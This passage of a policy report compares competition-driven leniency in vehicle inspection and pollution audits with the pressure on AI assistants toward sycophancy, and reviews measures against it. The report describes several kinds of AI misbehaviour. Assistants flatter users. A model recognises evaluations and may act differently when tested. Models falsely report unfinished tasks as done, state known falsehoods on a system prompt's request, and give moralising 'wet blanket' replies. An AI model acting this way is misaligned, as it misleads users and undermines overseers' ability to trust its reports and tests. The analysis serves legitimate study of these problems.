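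### Why American studies found small effects

Earlier American studies found much weaker effects of competition. *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market* (Hubbard, 1998) compared California firms that had a rival in the same nine-digit postal area, often a single block, with firms that did not. The pass rate was 80.2% with a rival and 78.4% without. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York. An additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, from 93%.

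Barahona and colleagues argue that these markets were already so competitive that one more rival made little difference. A Californian firm with no competitor on its block could still lose customers to one a few streets away. To test this, they applied the New York method to Santiago, counting the stations within one, two and three kilometres. They found no significant effect and could rule out one larger than 3 points. Yet emission readings in Chile clustered near zero and just below the legal limit, which suggests that some stations were manipulating tests.

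Hubbard's other results also suggest that comparing firms with and without a nearby rival misses most of the effect that pressure from customers has on inspectors. California's officials tested about 2,500 randomly chosen vehicles a year at the roadside, with no penalty for drivers whose cars failed. Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, reports that private inspectors' leniency cut the failure rate from about 40% to about 20% for comparable vehicles. That 20-point gap is about 11 times the 1.8-point difference Hubbard found between firms with and without a close rival, though some of it may have other causes, such as drivers preparing their cars for a planned inspection.

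Studies of AI assistants could make the same mistake. If competition has already made all the leading assistants more sycophantic, comparing countries that have five popular assistants with countries that have eight might show no difference. A better study would include companies that gain nothing from pleasing users, or follow one company as it starts to face competition.

### What a failed test costs a firm

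Most Californian inspectors worked for garages that could charge for repairing the cars they failed. This gave them a reason to be too strict, but the wish to keep customers was evidently stronger. Hubbard found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a firm where their car had passed than one where it had failed. In the long run, failing one more vehicle a month cost the average firm about $98 in monthly inspection revenue and $47 in profit. An earlier version of the study, *Consumer Beliefs and Buyer and Seller Behavior in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, put the loss for an independent garage at 5.6 inspections a month.

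Drivers took their business away from strict firms even though regulators kept each firm's failure rate secret. They seemed to judge firms by the results of only a few inspections. Hubbard argues that drivers had this much influence because they could easily switch firms and believed that some were much more lenient than others. By the same reasoning, people who think all AI assistants are equally agreeable have less reason to look for a more flattering one.

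New car dealers were not lenient with recent models when a warranty covered the repairs, failing them about as often as state officials did. Dealers had little to gain by helping these drivers pass, since a failed test did the drivers little harm. Chain stores and firms with many inspectors were also stricter than independent garages. In a firm with many inspectors, each one benefits less from a returning customer.

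### One company for each area

Barahona and colleagues' main proposal is to have companies compete for the exclusive right to inspect an area's cars. Ireland, Portugal and most of Spain already do this. It is rare in the United States, where Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, counted 27 states that license many private firms, 11 that run their own facilities and one with a private monopoly.

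The researchers estimate how much dirtier Chile's vehicles are than they would be if every area had a single company.

| | Santiago | Rest of Chile |
|---|---|---|
| Present system | +31.3% | +18.6% |
| No smog checks at all | +55.5% | +49.1% |

By these figures, competition removes more than half of the potential effect of smog checks in Santiago and over a third elsewhere. Switching to single companies would raise the ratio of benefits to costs from 3.6 to 5.9 in Santiago and from 2.6 to 3.3 elsewhere. Slower inspections would take up about $3 worth of each driver's time. Prices would probably not rise, since companies have bid somewhat less for larger stations.

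The calculation assumes that a company without rivals inspects honestly. Its owner doesn't need to attract drivers, but an employee could still take a bribe. The rule against repairing cars also matters, because a monopoly that did repairs could profit by failing cars that ought to pass.

A monopoly would be a less reliable remedy for sycophancy than for lenient inspections. Chilean drivers have to get an inspection, so the only station in town can be strict without losing them, but people can stop using AI assistants altogether.

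### Assigned stations and a tax on switching

A government that wants several inspection companies in a large city could assign each driver to a station, so that a lenient station would gain no customers. But some drivers would have good reasons to go elsewhere, such as a new job across town, so Barahona and colleagues suggest two ways to let them switch.

Drivers could trade their assigned places. A driver assigned to station A who prefers B would have to find someone at B willing to swap. Each station would keep the same number of drivers, so a station would gain nothing by being lenient. If trading were effortless, this would work as well as a monopoly.

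Trading places may be too much trouble in practice, so the alternative is to tax drivers who switch stations. In the model, a small tax would have no effect, because it would discourage as many drivers from leaving a lenient station as from joining one. A large enough tax would remove the advantage of leniency while still allowing some drivers to move. Neither scheme is supported here by evidence from practice, and Chilean officials warn that restricting drivers' choice might be unconstitutional without clear proof of a public benefit.

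### Stricter enforcement

Chile already supervises its stations closely. Officials make unannounced visits about once a week, and the ministry rotates them so that they don't become too friendly with the staff. Stations also send their test results to the ministry electronically. Pass rates still rose when competitors arrived. Between 2015 and 2024, the ministry cancelled the operating rights of only three companies for issuing certificates without an inspection.

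Manipulation is hard to see during a visit. California's STAR programme, which Salas (2018) adapted to Chilean data, compares each station's actual rejection rate with the rate expected for the vehicles it tests. This can identify a station that is much more lenient than others, but if the expected rate comes from other lenient stations, a station that cheats as much as they do will look normal. California also sends undercover officials with cars designed to fail, a test that doesn't depend on how other stations behave.

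### Independent auditors in Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, less than a proper audit usually cost, so some auditors were probably inventing readings. An experiment there changed who chose the auditors, how they were paid and who checked their work.

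Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a new system over two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to it and left the rest under the old rules. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
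- Independent engineers measured the pollution again for a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough for a factory to pass but not so low as to raise suspicion.

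Under the new system, auditors filed about 80% fewer false reports that a factory met a pollution standard. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they too reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the system probably did not work merely by attracting more honest firms.

Factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per factory and costs of $1,300.

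Because the experiment applied every part of the new system to the same factories, it can't show how much each part contributed. Auditors' pollution readings jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The parts also seem to depend on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with the checks, and without checks a randomly assigned auditor could still take a bribe. The experiment lasted only two years, so it can't show whether factories would eventually have found ways to corrupt the engineers who did the checking.

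### Who bears the harm

The main limit of the comparison with AI assistants is that a driver has little reason to regret an easy smog check, whereas a user harmed by flattering advice may choose a more candid assistant next time.

Chile's safety checks are a closer comparison, because bad brakes endanger the driver too. Competition still raised the safety pass rate by about 5 points, so the driver's own interest may have limited leniency but did not prevent it. Among first inspections of cars of all ages outside Santiago, about 21% failed the safety check and 6% failed the smog check, so a 5-point increase probably removed a much smaller share of rejections for safety than it would have for smog.

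Barahona and colleagues found no increase in traffic accidents. Accidents have many causes, so the researchers could have missed a small increase. They also suggest that drivers may learn about a fault even when the car passes, and then repair it or drive more carefully. A user whose assistant leaves out a criticism doesn't get that warning.

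## Measures against flattery in AI assistants

Few governments have the kind of power over AI assistants that Chile's government has over its inspection stations, so most measures against flattery come from the companies that also profit from users' approval. By their own tests, these companies have made their models much less sycophantic. It is less clear whether the models have improved in the conversations where flattery does the most harm, or whether the improvement can last if users prefer more flattering models.

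### Tests before a release

Until April 2025, OpenAI used its tests for faults such as hallucination (stating invented facts) and deception more to track progress than to block launches. After the GPT-4o rollback, it promised to treat these faults, and problems with personality or reliability, as possible reasons to block a release. It would do this based on testers' impressions, even if the A/B test looked good. It also added sycophancy tests to the release process, planned to let volunteers try some models early, and promised to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

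This rule targets the decision that went wrong, when OpenAI gave users' positive reactions more weight than testers' doubts. But managers who want the product to grow still decide which doubts are serious. Outsiders would rarely hear of a launch that OpenAI had stopped, so they can't easily tell whether the company keeps its promise.

OpenAI reported significant advances in minimising sycophancy with GPT-5, its next major model. The benchmark site Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists a sycophancy score of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the standard GPT-5 and 4 for the version that reasons before it answers. Those are reductions of 64% and 72%, so a company that tries to reduce sycophancy can apparently make a lot of progress in one generation. But the improvement may be harder to keep than it was to make, because GPT-5 also set off the #keep4o protests, and Turley said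 a later version of it was not connecting with users.

Anthropic's models have improved too. *Anthropic sycophancy reduction metrics for Claude 4.5 model family* (2026), a set of notes on a company announcement, records that the three Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and encouragement of users' delusions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 explains how the company now produces such scores. One AI model plays the user in simulated situations based on about 2,100 scenario descriptions. It can invent documents, restart a conversation and try another approach. A second model then reads the transcripts and scores the tested model on several dozen traits, including sycophancy, which Anthropic defines as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition. Over about 4,100 sessions, Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than earlier Claude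 models.

It was also less warm and less fun than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and more often discouraging or moralising, a fault Anthropic calls being a "wet blanket". Anthropic had similarly reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more wet-blanket replies. Two releases are weak evidence of a trade-off, though Naveed and Fain's objective chatbot was also both the most accurate and the least popular. If more candid models continue to be colder, users who reject them for their coldness will also be selecting against candour.

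On a related measure, Mythos 5.1 left out facts that the user would clearly find important about as often as other recent models did. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, a chatbot that chose which true facts to present misled wary users more often than one that made things up. A model could therefore praise users less and agree with them less openly, yet still give a one-sided account.

The scores are also hard to interpret on their own, because the judge scores every transcript for every trait, even when the scenario gives the model no opportunity to flatter. If flattery could arise in only one scenario in 20, and a model's score in those scenarios rose by 4 points on the ten-point scale, its average would rise by only 0.2. Anthropic therefore uses the scores mainly to compare models. The judge was Mythos 5, another Claude model, so it may have missed kinds of agreement that all Claude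 models fail to notice.

Models can also recognise when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the audit of Mythos 5.2, which succeeded Mythos 5.1 in November. In 43% of transcripts, the model's internal workings suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says little about how this changes the model's behaviour, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Claude is more candid with a simulated user than with a real one.

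One way around this is to look for sycophancy in ordinary conversations, as Anthropic did in *Who's in Charge?*. California's officials similarly tested cars at the roadside. But companies hold those conversations, and privacy is a good reason not to share them.

### Measuring what happens afterwards

A release test can stop a bad version, but it doesn't change the reward for approval that produced it. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should change that reward in at least one widely available, optional mode, training and judging it by users' long-term well-being. The company would look at whether users regretted their decisions, made progress toward their goals or had better relationships. Psychologists can already measure some of these outcomes with established questionnaires. The company would also set limits on harm to people outside the conversation,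 who don't rate the answers. This is like judging calculus teachers by how their students do in the next course. It remains a proposal, and no trial has shown that it works.

Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that delayed outcomes are difficult to train on. If someone talks to an assistant 200 times in six months and then regrets leaving a job, it is unclear which of those conversations training should discourage.

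Choosing between two finished versions is easier, because the company needs only one overall result for each. Suppose that 60% of people advised by the current version are glad of their decision six months later, and that a more candid version would raise this to 62%. A company would need about 9,500 survey replies per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one user in 20 replies, it would have to survey 190,000 people per version, a small number for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Delayed outcomes could therefore help a company decide which version to release, even if they are too sparse for training.

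The choice of outcome matters, however. A person whose assistant keeps telling them they were right to leave may well report less regret. People who have given up on the assistant may also not answer its surveys. The Air Force Academy avoided both problems because later exam results did not depend on students' opinions of their old teacher. Some advice can be judged by similar outcomes, such as whether a business survived or a debt shrank, but advice about a marriage mostly can't.

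A simpler change would be to drop the ratings that favour flattery, as Medicare dropped its questions about pain. But OpenAI considers thumbs ratings often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Dropping them from training would also leave the A/B tests in place, much as Medicare's decision left emergency doctors' Press Ganey scores in place.

### Training a model not to defer

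Most training methods against sycophancy need questions with known answers. In one of them, trainers add made-up opinions to the questions and reward the correct answer whatever the opinion is. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) tries to avoid the need for known answers by adapting the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Dražen Prelec published in 2004 for surveys on subjective matters, where nobody can check the answers.

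The training repeats four steps:

1. The model receives a true-or-false question together with a user's opinion about it.
2. It writes 64 separate replies. Each gives an answer and predicts what percentage of people would say "true".
3. A formula scores each reply by comparing it with the whole group.
4. Training makes the replies with above-average scores more likely.

The formula is

score = ln(actual share giving this answer / predicted share) − penalty for a poor prediction,

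where the predicted share is a kind of average of all 64 predictions. It rewards an answer for being more common than the group expected, which is different from rewarding the most common answer.

For example, a user wrongly believes that a statement is true. Of the 64 replies, 40 say "true" and 24 say "false", and every reply includes a prediction that 75% will say "true". "True" is less common than predicted (62.5%), so it scores ln(0.625/0.75) = −0.18. "False" is more common than predicted (37.5% against 25%), so it scores +0.41. The penalty is 0.04 for every reply. Training therefore favours the candid minority of replies without being given the correct answer.

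The theory is that people who hold a view treat it as some evidence of what others think. They should therefore expect the rest of the group to underestimate how common the view is, so answering sincerely gives them the best chance of a high score. A reply that only repeats the user's opinion discards that information. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, for a large enough group with accurate predictions, a sycophantic reply scores lower on average than an honest one.

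Without accurate predictions, the method can increase sycophancy. If all the replies in the example had predicted an even split, agreement would have been the surprisingly common answer, and training would have encouraged it. The researchers expected sycophancy to rise until the predictions improved, and it did in four of five runs. When they removed the penalty for poor predictions, the model ended up giving the same answer to everything.

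SmolLM3, a small open model with 3 billion parameters, had the best result. Before training, it changed 23% of its answers to 100 test questions when the user voiced an opinion. After training, it changed 4%, and its accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Three of the other four small models hardly changed on this test. In longer conversations where users kept pushing back, all five models held out longer on average after training, although the gains for two of them could have been due to chance.

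Training on known answers worked slightly better than truth serum on SmolLM3, cutting the share of changed answers to 1%, and used about one eightieth of the computing power. Truth serum is therefore mainly of interest where nobody has the answers. The proofs don't explain why rewarding only good predictions reduced sycophancy nearly as much as the full formula did. They also assume that a model's 64 replies behave like 64 people, each with some private knowledge. The reward favours whatever the model already believes, so a model with a mistaken belief would learn to defend it.

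The researchers tested only questions with a definite answer, but Prelec intended his rule for matters of opinion. In principle, a model could learn in the same way to judge whether a user was in the wrong in a quarrel. That would be more valuable than another method for true-or-false questions, because validation seems to do the most harm in personal advice, where correct answers are scarcest.

None of these methods gives a company a reason to use it. In Gujarat, the accuracy bonus was combined with a rule that factories could no longer choose their auditors. If a company trains its model to be candid but then chooses among versions by user retention, it may undo the gains from that training.

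### Prompts, settings and warnings

Users can get more candid answers by changing how they ask. As Mytsyk and colleagues report, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found that turning a user's claim into a neutral question reduced sycophancy more than instructing the model not to be sycophantic. Instead of writing "My sister is being unreasonable", a user could describe what happened and ask who was being unreasonable. A company could also reword messages automatically before they reach the model. That would help people who don't realize their phrasing matters, who are probably most at risk.

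Companies have put more effort into settings. In November 2025, OpenAI added "Candid" to ChatGPT's personalities, which also include "Friendly". Anderson and colleagues would go beyond tone and let users choose a role for the assistant. A concierge carries out requests, a collaborator thinks a problem through with the user, and a coach challenges the user when it matters. The assistant would have to explain briefly why it disagreed, and the user could overrule it.

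Such settings still leave the decision partly to the preference that caused the problem. More than half of the participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study chose the sycophantic chatbot, and people who most want validation will presumably choose the most flattering setting. But a setting also lets people decide in advance. Someone who selects a coach on a calm day may be glad of it during a quarrel, when they would not have asked for criticism. Being able to overrule the coach protects the user's freedom but also makes it easy to abandon the earlier decision.

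Defaults probably matter more than which other options are offered. Few people with access to GPT-4o kept selecting it once it was no longer the default. A company that made candor the default and offered validation on request would reduce sycophancy for most people, at the risk of losing some of them as users.

The company can also limit what a setting controls, for example by letting users choose how warm the assistant sounds but not whether it mentions the other side of a dispute. Medicare's later questions about pain had a similar aim, since they rewarded communication instead of relief. Rathje and colleagues' results suggest that this approach could work. However, recent Claude models became cooler as they became less sycophantic, which suggests that it is hard in practice to reduce sycophancy without also reducing warmth.

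Warnings look less effective. Knowing about the bias only partly protected the simulated user in Chandra and colleagues' study, and labeling sycophantic replies as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive to Cheng and colleagues' participants.

Published comparisons of AI assistants could do more to reduce flattery if they were read by schools and employers, which have more reason to look for a candid assistant because they are choosing for other people. Individual users might use the comparisons to find flattering assistants, as Cornell students used published grades to find lenient courses. Anthropic has released Petri, its automated audit tool, so that anyone can compare models. *Anthropic sycophancy reduction metrics for Claude 4.5 model family* reports that the Claude 4.5 models did better on Anthropic's sycophancy test in November 2025 than every other leading model tested. A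 company's models may do well on its own test partly because it trains them for the same things, so results from independent testers would be more convincing.

### Officials' demands and new laws

American officials have asked for more than companies have volunteered. Georgetown Law (2025) describes a letter from 44 state attorneys general pressing AI executives about harm to children and teenagers, and follow-up letters from the California and Delaware attorneys general to OpenAI's board. In December 2025, attorneys general from dozens of states and territories wrote to the leading companies, asking them to let outsiders audit their models for sycophantic and delusional answers. These letters don't create new legal duties, so a company can refuse, but it risks a lawsuit under existing consumer protection law.

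The laws mostly concern companionship and time spent. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours and remind the user that it isn't human. An early version of the bill would also have restricted reward tactics that encourage excessive use. Legislators removed that provision, which was the closest to this report's subject because it dealt with how companies keep users.

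The European Union's AI Act bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and are reasonably likely to cause them significant harm. That might cover a chatbot designed to isolate someone from their family. The ban would be hard to apply to everyday agreement, since the harm from any one answer is small and the company may not have intended it. China's internet regulator took a more direct approach in December 2025, in draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities. The draft forbids providers from making users' dependence a design goal.

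OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a policy that the model should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. For users under 18, the company tests for emotional reliance with difficult cases based on real use, and Astra did better on them than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But a chatbot that discourages dependence can still be sycophantic. For example, it could encourage a lonely teenager to turn to parents and friends, as the policy intends, after assuring the teenager that every recent argument was someone else's fault.

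A binding limit on sycophancy would protect candid companies from losing users to more flattering rivals, much as Harvard's cap on A's is meant to protect strict teachers. But the rule would be hard to write, because sycophantic answers are much harder to count than A's. Georgetown Law proposes independent audits and public disclosure, which wouldn't require a fixed limit but would depend on tests that models may be able to detect.

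### Customers who lose by flattery

Some customers want candour for business reasons. A firm that pays for code needs it to work, and an analyst who presents a flattering forecast to a client may have to explain a year later why it was wrong.

There is some sign of paying customers' influence. An AI model that reports a job as finished when it isn't is telling the customer what they want to hear, but the customer can check the claim. Anthropic screens its training records for cases in which a model's final report clearly contradicts what it did. On a shared set of training tasks, this happened in 0.59% of attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% by Mythos 5.1. In the simulated conversations, Mythos 5.1 was also less likely than earlier models to claim it had completed tasks that it hadn't. Paying customers may not be the cause, though, because Anthropic's staff also rely on the models, which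 gives the company its own reasons to care about this.

Companies also seem to think that candour sells. When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it advertised the model's answers as free of flattery. The advertisement reflects what customers want to believe they are buying, but it is poor evidence of how the model behaves, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiment thought that a sycophantic chatbot was fair.

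This pressure may also help people who ask for personal advice, depending on how far training for one purpose carries over to another. Companies generally sell the same models to firms and to the public, so a model that has learned to admit that its code failed might also be readier to tell a user that their plan will fail. But companies could also learn to offer an exacting assistant for work and an indulgent one for personal use. In *Who's in Charge?*, the risk of an assistant distorting users' beliefs, values or actions was already far higher in conversations about relationships than in those about software.

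Business customers don't always want candour, either. Some build products for the public on another company's model and control the system prompt, and a shop or a companion app may earn more if its assistant pleases people. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that asked it to state something it knew to be false, if it judged the harm to be low. A model that sees one conversation at a time could easily judge a small untruth that keeps a customer happy to be harmless.

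### Remedies that assistants lack

Rival assistants have no equivalent of the databases that show doctors a patient's earlier prescriptions. Users can choose to transfer their history from one assistant to another, but those who would benefit most from including the first assistant's objections can leave them out. Transferring history might even increase flattery, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models agreed more when they had a profile of the user.

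Assistants also have no close equivalent of Norway's emergency centres, where patients see whichever doctor is on duty. The nearest is an employer or school that provides one assistant for everyone. Users can't easily switch at work or school, but they can open another app on their phones, and the organisation may choose a product by asking whether people like it. Assigning assistants to the public at random would be hard to justify, because an official who chose people's assistants could also choose what those assistants told them about politics.

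A flat subscription removes an AI company's reward for longer conversations, but the company still loses the whole fee if the customer cancels. A doctor on a fixed salary doesn't lose pay when a patient leaves.

Independent checks, such as California's undercover cars, may be the most promising remedy to copy. Researchers could pose as ordinary customers, bring invented quarrels and bad business plans to the consumer version of each assistant, and publish how often it went along with them. They would need no access to private conversations, but they would have to repeat the tests after every update and make their invented users convincing enough that the assistant didn't recognise a test.
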